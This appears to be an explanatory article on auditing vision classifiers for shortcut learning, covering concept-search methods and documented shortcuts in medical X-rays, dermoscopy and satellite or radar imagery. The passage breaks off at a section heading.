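# Auditing vision models for shortcuts by searching their internal concepts

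## What shortcuts are and what a concept search looks for

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "horse" or "melanoma". Developers feed it thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until it returns the right labels. The classifier can learn any pattern that predicts the labels, even one that has nothing to do with the object. For example, if most of the sick patients in a collection of X-rays come from one hospital, that hospital's tag on the film also predicts illness.

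A concept search is one proposed safeguard. Before anyone uses the classifier, an auditor searches its internal parts for any that respond to a suspect feature, such as a tag, ruler or watermark, and then checks whether that feature changes the output.

### The horse watermark

The standard example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers on 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used it to compare a deep neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes the statistics of many small image patches in one long list of numbers. The classifier then takes a weighted sum of those numbers. The network usually scored much higher. On sheep it reached an average precision (a score for ranking the true sheep pictures above the rest) of 74.04%, against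 49.58% for the Fisher vector model. On horses the two nearly tied, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

Despite the tie, the two models relied on different parts of the picture. Bach and colleagues drew heatmaps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the bottom-left corner, where the photograph carried a copyright tag. A follow-up, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), found that about a fifth of the horse pictures in the set carried such a tag. Cutting the tag out of a picture stopped the Fisher vector model from returning "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the model's answer from "car" to "horse". The network's answer on the horse pictures hardly changed. These are demonstrations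 on single pictures, but the average heatmap for the horse class shows the same bright corner.

This went unnoticed for so long probably because nobody had checked thousands of images for a watermark, according to Samek and Müller (2019) in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The pictures were collected automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had one. The usual test, which measures accuracy on pictures held back from training, could not reveal the problem either. In the appendix to the preprint, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), the same team reported the watermark on about a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets, so using it raised a model's test accuracy. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, describe this as a general fault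 of evaluation, because splitting one collection at random copies its biases into both parts.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons as a toy example of shortcut learning. In every training picture, the star was in the top right or bottom left, and the moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes, because it had learned to use location. Shape would have worked as well on the original layout, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Telling the three rules apart requires test pictures that break the original pattern, and someone has to think of that pattern first.

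The model in the horse case was not a neural network, so it had no hidden layers for a concept search to examine. But neural networks can pick up the same watermark. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to flag the PASCAL VOC horses as anomalies among ordinary pictures. On some horse pictures, the network's heatmaps scored the lower-left watermark above the horse.

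### Shortcuts and artifacts

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. An auditor wants to find the shortcut before the model fails, so a definition based on how the model makes its decisions is more useful. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature spurious, and says it becomes a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. A shortcut is therefore a cue that the model uses and that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence for it.

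An artifact is a feature left in an image by how it was made or handled, such as a ruler, a tag, a watermark or a border. It is a shortcut only for a model that relies on it. The horse watermark was a shortcut for the Fisher vector model but a harmless artifact for the network compared with it.

Some shortcuts involve no artifact. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so a classifier that labels the bird by its background relies on a real pattern, but one its developers did not want it to use. If the task were to identify the habitat, the background would be the proper evidence. Someone who understands the task therefore has to decide whether a concept is a shortcut, because a search through the model cannot determine this.

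### What there is to search

To a computer a picture is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small units, called neurons, and each neuron computes

$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big),$$

where the $a_i$ are the numbers from the layer before, the weights $w_{ij}$ and the offset $b_j$ come from training, and $\rho$ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The result $a_j$ is the neuron's activation. Early layers tend to respond to edges and corners, later ones to larger shapes and whole objects. The last layer gives one score per label.

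In many image networks, a small detector slides across the whole picture, and its responses at all positions form a channel. If a layer has 512 neurons, its activations for one picture are 512 numbers, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted mix of neurons. Directions matter because a mix of forty neurons might represent "ruler" even if no single neuron does. Neurons, channels and directions are all components, meaning units that an auditor can examine separately. The features that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a layer's activations are also components.

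Attribution assigns each pixel or component a score for its contribution to one output. The heatmaps in the horse study came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer, and each neuron divides its share $R_j$ among the neurons that fed it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the amount that neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$. At the end the pixel scores add up to the output. A heatmap of this kind shows where in a picture the score came from. A person still has to look at the bright corner and see that there is a tag in it, one picture at a time.

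A concept search starts from the concept instead, so it needs some link between a word like "watermark" and a component that is only a stream of numbers. One common link is a semantic model, a separate model trained on images and text together. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and both put out lists of numbers of the same length. Training on hundreds of millions of pictures with captions moved each picture's list towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. As a result a photograph of a ruler and the words "a photo of a ruler" land close together in one shared space. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists,

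$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An auditor can collect the pictures that excite a component most, place them in this space and see which words lie nearest. Those words are CLIP's description of the pictures. The classifier under audit may never have learned from a word of text.

### Encoded versus relied on

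Finding a component that responds to rulers does not show that the model uses rulers to make its predictions.

A concept is encoded in a layer if it can be read from the layer's activations. The usual way to test this is with a linear probe, a simple classifier $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat{y}$ is the probe's prediction of the concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that high probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether the model depends on it.

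A model relies on a concept if changing the concept changes the model's output. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure this reliance for an artifact tied to one label. They take pictures that lack the artifact and that the model does not give that label, add the artifact, and calculate the share that switch to the label. They call a model spurious if the share exceeds 0.85, and normal if it stays below 0.1 for every label and every artifact they test. Many real models may well fall in the wide range between these thresholds.

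Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, give an example of a concept that a model encodes without relying on it. They pasted a synthetic microscope-lens artifact into a chosen share of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset and trained one classifier at each of ten levels, including a clean one that never saw the artifact. They then ran the clean model and the one trained at the 40% level on the same auditing dataset, the set of images an auditor feeds through a model. The artifact showed up in the early layers of both models because it was in the pictures, but it faded out over the last few layers of the clean model and persisted to the output in the other.

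Linear probes blurred this difference. As Rane and colleagues made the artifact more common among the melanoma pictures in the auditing dataset, the probe's score for it in the clean model's late layers rose, reaching up to 12% of the total importance over all the concepts tested. The model had not changed, but its late layers carried information about melanoma, and melanoma predicted the artifact in those pictures, so a probe could predict one from the other. Their own method, which credits a concept only with what the other concepts and the label do not already explain, kept the artifact below 1%. The claim that the clean model does not rely on the artifact rests partly on its training history, which is not conclusive because a network can react to an object it has never seen. The artifact's near-zero share at the output makes the claim believable.

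The reverse mismatch also occurs. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a network to count simple shapes, then copied activations from its run on one picture into its run on another. In the middle layers, copying the activations of a single shape from a two-shape picture into a one-shape picture changed the answer from one to two, although probes could barely decode the count there. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from the same places with over 90% accuracy, but copying had no effect. An auditor who relies on probes alone can therefore miss information the network uses and flag information it doesn't use.

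### What would make an audit reliable

An audit can miss a shortcut that the model uses, or raise a false alarm by reporting one that the model does not use. Either rate means little without the other, because an audit that flags everything never misses. Some existing detectors have this problem. *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit, runs 13 shortcut detectors on medical images, and three of them raised an alarm every time on data with no shortcut.

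Even modest error rates add up over a long list. Suppose an auditor checks 50 artifacts, two of which the model uses as shortcuts. The auditor's method misses one in five real shortcuts and falsely flags one in twenty of the other artifacts. On average, the audit reports 1.6 real shortcuts and 2.4 false ones, so most of what it flags is wrong. The developers may then retrain a sound model or learn to ignore the audit.

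The result is also needed before the model goes into use. Testing accuracy at a new hospital will eventually expose many shortcuts, but only after the model has made harmful errors on patients there. Nobody has a full list of a real model's shortcuts, so the miss rate can't be computed directly. Researchers instead plant artifacts in training data, as Rane and colleagues did, and check whether a method finds them.

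Finding a shortcut depends largely on whether the auditor knows what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a trained model for detecting knee arthritis, due to be used in a hospital, that relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. If she suspects tags, she can add one to clean pictures and watch the predictions. If she doesn't, she may only inspect pictures without the tag, where the faulty model's explanations can look just like a sound model's. The explanation methods they tested could confirm a visible artifact that the user already suspected, but were not effective at revealing one that the user did not. The horse watermark was an unknown artifact until 2015. Any auditor would now check for watermarks, but that check won't reveal other kinds of artifacts in a new dataset.

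An audit by concept search starts with a query list of artifacts the auditor decides to look for. The auditor then assembles a dataset that contains those artifacts, runs it through the model and records the activations. The search either matches the model's components to the list, using words or example images, or groups the model's behaviour without a list, and a person then names the groups. For each match, the auditor must test whether the model relies on the artifact. The most direct way is an insertion test, which adds the artifact to clean images and measures how the predictions change. If the search finds nothing, the auditor has to judge whether the model is free of shortcuts or the search was too weak to find them.

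## Documented shortcuts in medical images

Most of a query list for medical images comes from documented cases of models using the wrong evidence. The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2023 and involve chest X-rays, hip X-rays and magnified photographs of moles. Some of the cues are objects with everyday names, such as a ruler, and others are properties of the whole image that a person may not notice.

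Most of these studies report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random one without it, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some also report sensitivity and specificity, which depend on the score threshold for reporting disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it does not flag.

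### Drains, ink and rulers

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. X-rays taken after treatment often show the drain, and hospital archives hold many of these X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain, then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one.

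An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The evidence that it used the drain is strong but indirect, because the comparison did not involve editing drains into or out of images. Doctors do not insert drains at random, so patients with and without drains may also differ in how visible the collapse is.

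The gap in performance between pneumothorax images with and without chest drains also appears elsewhere. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte et al., 2022) trained networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Two data science students with no medical background learned to recognise drains from published guides, then labelled images until they had 300 pneumothorax cases with a drain. Networks trained on 24,000 images detected pneumothorax with an average AUC of 0.85 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The gap appeared at all four training-set sizes, from 4,000 images up.

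Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such groups. In the first, which they call schema completion, an expert lists the relevant subgroups in advance and labels the test images accordingly. Like a query list, this misses any subgroup the expert leaves out. The list can also become outdated when a new treatment leaves new marks in the images.

The radiologist found the drains by the second method, reviewing errors. The third method was automatic. An algorithm grouped the pneumothorax images by their activations in the network's last hidden layer. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors and 84% of those in the group with few. The same algorithm failed to separate out metal implants in a set of limb X-rays (29% against 26%). Even where it worked, the researchers already knew about the drains; otherwise, someone would have had to compare the two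 groups of X-rays and spot the difference.

Skin cancer provides cleaner evidence because researchers can photograph the same mole twice. Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affected a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink on the skin. The ink cut specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, raising the number of false alarms among the benign moles from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, there were only three false alarms. This was fewer than in the unmarked pictures, so something else around the moles may also have been raising the scores, or the tighter framing may have helped. The ink probably had this effect because melanomas in the training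 pictures had ink around them more often than benign moles did.

The ruler is perhaps the most repeated example of a shortcut in medical images. People usually trace it to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a 2018 letter by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a 2019 review of medical AI by Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, describes an algorithm that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers were more common in pictures of cancer. The review does not give the size of the effect.

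In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, then ran them through a commercial network. Without a scale bar, specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six designs reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means the network classified every benign mole as a melanoma. The other two designs made no significant difference.

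"Scale bar" on a query list therefore covers several cues, and an auditor who tests one harmless design could wrongly remove the whole entry. Only two designs significantly reduced the AUC, in one case to 0.520. The other harmful designs apparently raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, so the ranking stayed mostly intact. A higher cut-off might have offset much of their effect, but only for a clinic that always used the same bar.

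### Markers, borders and posture in COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020 several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to examine what such networks learn. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific articles and other online sources, and the negative ones came from the NIH collection, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the disease. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

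The researchers then drew heatmaps, which often highlighted the lungs, where the signs of disease are, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows that authors had drawn on their figures, the edges of the picture and the outline of the heart. As a second check, they trained a generative adversarial network to redraw pictures from one collection so that they pass for pictures from another. To turn a negative X-ray into a positive one, the network made the lungs cloudier, a real sign of COVID-19, but it also often changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders.

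Both methods only identify possible shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues tested them by editing the X-rays. They swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, dividing the odds by almost 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative X-ray's log-odds as much, and none lowered the positive X-ray's as much.

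Posture also affected the predictions. In the positive collection, the patients' shoulders tended to reach the top edge of the picture. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700. These results are for individual pictures, so the typical effect could be much smaller, but they show that the networks used both cues at least some of the time.

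DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish data, where the positive and negative X-rays came from one region and one research team. These networks still did well on new X-rays from the same collection and poorly on outside ones, so the mixture of sources was not the only problem. Simpler models showed the same drop in performance.

### Cues spread over the whole picture

Cropping an X-ray to the lungs removes the markers and borders, but other traces of its source remain. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Because of this difference, a rule that ignored the image and scored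 each patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861 on the two collections combined.

A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new pictures from the same mixture. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai pictures alone and 0.733 on NIH pictures alone, so part of the high combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. It scored 0.815 on the Indiana pictures, but that figure is imprecise because the set had just 39 cases of pneumonia.

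To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients with controlled pneumonia rates. With a rate of 5% at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on test images from the two hospitals combined and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the combined AUC rose to 0.899, while the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The overall pneumonia rate was the same in both training sets, so the network had evidently learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

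The researchers also trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH pictures. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's side, and people often retell the study as the story of a network that read this token. But the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment, processing or file compression could all leave such widespread traces. An auditor who searched for "metal token", found nothing and declared the model free of hospital effects could therefore be badly wrong.

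Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The researchers later learned that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency images with inverted brightness and distinctive text. These differences are obvious once pointed out, but the researchers noticed them only when they looked through the images by hand.

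Later work isolated two parts of such a signature, contrast and sharpness. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) split 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Since no patient had a disease, the networks could only learn the altered property. Before using the networks as detectors, the researchers checked that they scored near 0.5 on a COVID-19 collection with no expected contrast or sharpness difference, and that they separated the classes perfectly once such a difference was added.

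On COVIDx, a popular public collection, the sharpness and contrast detectors distinguished positive from negative cases with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, both AUCs were close to 0.5. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on those three. A model trained on data from Henry Ford Health scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the other three. Because the detectors examine a dataset and not a model, they show that a shortcut was available but not that the COVIDx model used it, and COVIDx may well have contained others.

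Zhang and colleagues also applied the detectors to synthetic X-rays from RoentGen, a model that generates X-rays from text descriptions. The contrast detector distinguished these realistic-looking images from real X-rays almost perfectly. Developers who fill gaps in their training data with synthetic images could therefore create a new shortcut, for example if all the images of a rare disease are synthetic.

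X-rays also contain traces of how a hospital treats its patients. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. They trained networks to predict 19 other facts about each patient and visit from the image, and all did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, the easiest to predict, and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. A model that used only the facts about the visit, with no image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model.

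The researchers then asked what the image model could do without these clues. They built test sets in which patients with and without fractures resembled each other in more and more ways:

| Matched on | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random sample) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient facts, including recent falls and pain | 0.67 |
| All patient facts and facts about the visit | 0.52 |

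On the last test set, the model did no better than guessing. This is strong evidence that it relied on the patient and visit facts as a group, but it does not identify which visible trace the model used for any of them.

Hip-fracture models don't always rely on this shortcut. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an earlier model from another team, and its AUC was 0.99 both with and without matching, although they had fewer variables to match on.

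Age and sex are harder to class as shortcuts. Older people break their hips more often, so a model that infers age from the bones is using a genuine risk factor. But the doctor already knows the patient's age and may count it twice when combining it with the model's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats the model's score and the patient data as independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model trained on both the image and the patient data. Skin tone is a similar cue, and Pathak and colleagues list it with rulers and lighting in their survey of shortcuts in skin-lesion models.

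### Why good results at another hospital are not enough

Testing on outside data exposed the shortcuts in the pneumonia and COVID-19 models, but such a test reveals a shortcut only if the link between the cue and the disease is weaker in the new data. Outside testing was also rare for a long time. Kelly and colleagues cite a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of medical-image AI had done it.

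Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 60% of the patients with a disease are men, and 40% of those without it are. A model that recognizes only the patient's sex has an AUC of 0.60 at both hospitals, so testing the first hospital's model at the second looks like a success.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts also work on data from other hospitals. Networks they trained to recognize a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, still worked on such data. The same difference in posture between positive and negative patients also appeared in both of their datasets. Their COVID-19 models kept half of their performance on outside data, but some of that half may have come from cues like these. They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the performance. That seems plausible, but they did not measure how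 much of the retained half came from signs of disease and how much from shortcuts.

Zech and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a model could learn a common medical practice and perform well at many hospitals, yet be of little clinical use. Chest drains are an example. Doctors at both Stanford and the NIH treat pneumothorax with drains, so the shortcut works at both. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also tested their Stanford-trained networks on NIH X-rays, the AUC on an even mix of pneumothoraces with and without drains fell from 0.81 to 0.74. A developer might attribute that drop to ordinary differences between hospitals. But the AUC on the NIH data was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without, a gap of almost 16 points, compared with 8 at Stanford.

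A test on outside data can also miss a shortcut because the cue is absent. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) added watermarks to MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with written reports. They assigned a different symbol to each of five findings, such as fluid around the lungs. In training, 81% of the images carried the symbols for the findings present, 9% carried the symbols for the findings absent, and 10% carried none. They then tested the models on 234 X-rays from CheXpert.

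On clean CheXpert pictures, a standard network trained on the watermarked data had an average AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.866 for the same network trained on clean data. A developer who ran only this external test would have had no reason to suspect a problem. When the researchers added the correct symbols to the positive pictures, the AUC of the watermark-trained network rose to 1.000. When they added the symbols to the negative pictures instead, it fell to 0.001, which means the network scored the negative picture higher in almost every pair of one positive and one negative picture. The network could classify X-rays quite well without the symbols, but it relied on a symbol instead of the X-ray whenever one was present.

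Palepu and Beam also trained a CLIP-type model on the X-rays and their reports, reasoning that this might make it ignore marks that the reports never mention. The large general-purpose models increasingly used in medicine often learn in a similar way, from pictures and text without hand-made labels. The researchers then trained both this model and the standard network further on a small set of clean pictures. With misleading symbols, the standard network still scored 0.012, while the image-and-text model scored 0.648.

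The comparison somewhat favors the image-and-text model because it received a new output layer for the further training, and that layer learned only from clean pictures. The standard network kept its old output layer. Before the further training, the image-and-text model scored only 0.165 with misleading symbols, so learning from reports had not stopped it from using the watermarks. The planted link was also stronger than most real links.

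### Which cues a word search could catch

The table sorts the cues by what a search with words would need. "Visible" means a person who has been told about the cue could see it in a single picture.

| Cue | Visible? | Easy to name? | In one place? | How researchers found or confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Yes, with some training | Yes | Roughly | Radiologist's review of errors |
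| Surgical ink | Yes | Yes | Near the mole | Photographs with and without ink |
| Ruler or scale bar | Yes | Yes, but designs differ | Yes | Adding bars to pictures |
| Side marker or text | Yes | Yes | Usually a corner | Heatmaps, then swapping markers |
| Raised shoulders | Yes | With a phrase | Top corners | Heatmaps, then moving the shoulders |
| Inverted brightness | Yes | Yes | No | Looking through pictures by hand |
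| Contrast or sharpness | Sometimes | Yes | No | Detectors trained for the purpose |
| Hospital signature | Mostly not | No | No | Training a network to name the hospital |
| Scanner model | Mostly not | By brand, not by look | No | Hospital records and matched test sets |
| Priority of the order | No | By record, not by look | No | Hospital records and matched test sets |
| Age or sex | Partly | Yes | No | Training networks to predict them |

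None of these discoveries came from a concept search, partly because most of the cases are older than the tools. The closest was the grouping of activations in the drain study, but that came after the radiologist had noticed the drains. SemanticLens, a more recent tool for matching a model's components with words, has been used on a melanoma classifier.

A word search can succeed only if the semantic model links the word to how the cue looks in the images. Ink, rulers and printed letters are the best candidates because they look much the same in medical images as in ordinary photographs. A chest drain is harder to find because it appears on an X-ray as a thin pale line. The two students needed guides to recognize it, so a semantic model trained on everyday photographs may not recognize it either. A model trained on X-rays and reports is more likely to, since radiologists often mention drains.

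Posture, contrast and inverted brightness are easy to describe but hard to search for, because they are properties of the whole image. If a component responds to X-rays with raised shoulders, the images that activate it most are all chest X-rays, so the closest description will probably be "chest X-ray". The auditor would have to search for raised shoulders specifically, and the semantic model would have to distinguish those images from other chest X-rays. Age and sex are also easy to describe but present the same problem.

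A text search probably can't find hospital signatures or scanner types. The auditor could type in a manufacturer's name, but the search would work only if the semantic model's training captions had named the manufacturer. Hospital records are more useful. If nearly all the images that activate a component come from one machine, the auditor can see that in the records, even though no word describes the pattern.

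Clinical records also omit some causes of model failure. *Beyond Metadata*, a July 2026 paper on hidden patient groups, reports that site-specific artifacts and differences in care cause failures that often do not match the information developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about properties of the image signal that clinical records leave out. It also argues that grouping images by a network's activations may not find such properties, because training pushes networks to ignore irrelevant variation.

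That objection is weaker for shortcuts than for other failures, because a model that relies on a cue must carry some trace of it in its activations. Scanner differences can even dominate the activations. When Badgeley and colleagues ran their hip X-rays through a network trained on everyday pictures, the model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten main directions of variation. An auditor would easily find the scanner differences there if somebody had recorded which scanner took each X-ray.

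## Documented shortcuts in aerial and satellite images

Remote-sensing classifiers use images taken from aircraft or satellites to map crops, assess damaged buildings and recognise vehicles. There is less evidence of shortcuts here than in medicine. The best-measured cases involve an object's surroundings, such as the ground around a vehicle. For region, season, sensor and image borders, most of the evidence shows only that accuracy falls or that an artifact exists, not whether a model relies on the cue.

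### Neighbouring patches in crop mapping

A hyperspectral camera records each pixel in a hundred or more narrow wavelength bands, so it can separate crops that look equally green to the eye. Labelling is expensive, and a dataset is often one large image. Indian Pines, a standard benchmark, is a single scene of 145 by 145 pixels with 16 classes of land cover.

A typical classifier labels one pixel at a time from a small square patch around it. Developers usually pick the training pixels at random and test on the rest, so a test pixel is often right next to a training pixel. With patches of 7 by 7 pixels, the patches around two side-by-side pixels share 42 of their 49 pixels. If 30% of the pixels go into training, a test pixel with eight labelled neighbours has a 94% chance that at least one of them is in the training set. A model can then score well by memorising the labels of training patches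 that largely overlap the test patches.

*A Survey of Sampling Methods for Hyperspectral Remote Sensing* (Decker and Borghetti, 2025) covers a second leak, separate from this overlap. Nearby pixels resemble each other even when their patches do not overlap, partly because light from one pixel spills into the next in the sensor. Random sampling can therefore inflate the results of even a model that sees only single pixels. The survey describes a 2018 experiment in which Lange and colleagues trained a small network on two kinds of split and measured Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true labels and 0 for chance. The network scored above 0.9 with the leaky split and 0.2 with one that reduced the leak. The best published method at the time had reached 0.84.

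Dabo, Linardi and Paris (2026), in *Rethinking HyperSpectral Image Classification (HSIC) Benchmark with Explainability (xAI)*, asked whether leakage also changes what a model uses. They trained five networks on each of three scenes, once with random sampling and once with a strict split, which trains on one side of the scene, tests on the other and masks a margin between them. On Indian Pines, accuracy was 95% to 100% with random sampling and 39% to 65% with the strict split. On Salinas, another crop scene, accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 82% and 86%.

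For three of the networks they then set a small square at the centre of each patch to zero and calculated

$$\text{AMIE} = E[p(y \mid X)] - E[p(y \mid X_{\text{centre}=0})],$$

where $p(y \mid X)$ is the model's probability for the correct label of patch $X$. A large value means that the model needs the centre. With the strict split the values were consistently positive, though smaller for one of the networks. With random sampling, erasing the central pixel changed almost nothing. Larger squares erased so much of the patch that the measure soon hit its ceiling and stopped being informative.

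These results are consistent with a model recognising a place from the whole patch, but they do not prove that it does. The networks in the strict split also trained on 60% to 70% of the pixels, against 30% for random sampling, so leakage was not the only difference. A model could also stay accurate without the central pixel because the pixels around it show the same crop. Dabo and colleagues conclude that leakage obscures the link between the central pixel and the label, and the evidence supports little more than that.

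### The ground around a vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from radar echoes. MSTAR, a set of SAR images of ten military vehicles, has been the main test of vehicle recognition in such images for more than 25 years. By 2004, researchers had noticed that the ground helped identify the vehicles, because the training and test images share the same ground.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this with a modern network. He trained separate copies on whole images, on images with the vehicle blanked out, and on images with everything blanked out except a square around the vehicle. He also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle.

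| Test pictures | Whole picture | Vehicle hidden | Only the square around the vehicle | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

With the vehicle hidden in MSTAR images, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, the network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. The ground therefore predicts the vehicle, but this result doesn't show that a network trained on whole pictures uses the ground, because each column comes from a different network. The new scenes give indirect evidence that it does. On those scenes, the network trained on whole pictures did worse than the one trained with little background, probably because the background misled it.

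Other experiments changed the pictures given to an already trained classifier. Shaya cites Belloni and colleagues, who found that blanking out the ground cut accuracy on MSTAR from 98% to 33%, almost as low as blanking out the vehicle (27%). Blank backgrounds are unfamiliar to the network, which may explain some of that drop. Replacing the ground with different ground is a fairer test, and Geng and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy to between 50% and 60%. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the ground contributes using Shapley values, which divide a model's output among the regions of a picture. They attribute the problem partly to the similar ground texture in the training and test pictures.

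Training on more radar images did not remove the cue. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicle hidden, almost six points more than the network pretrained on photographs. The two scored the same on whole images, so the usual benchmark would not reveal the difference.

### Buildings judged by their neighbours

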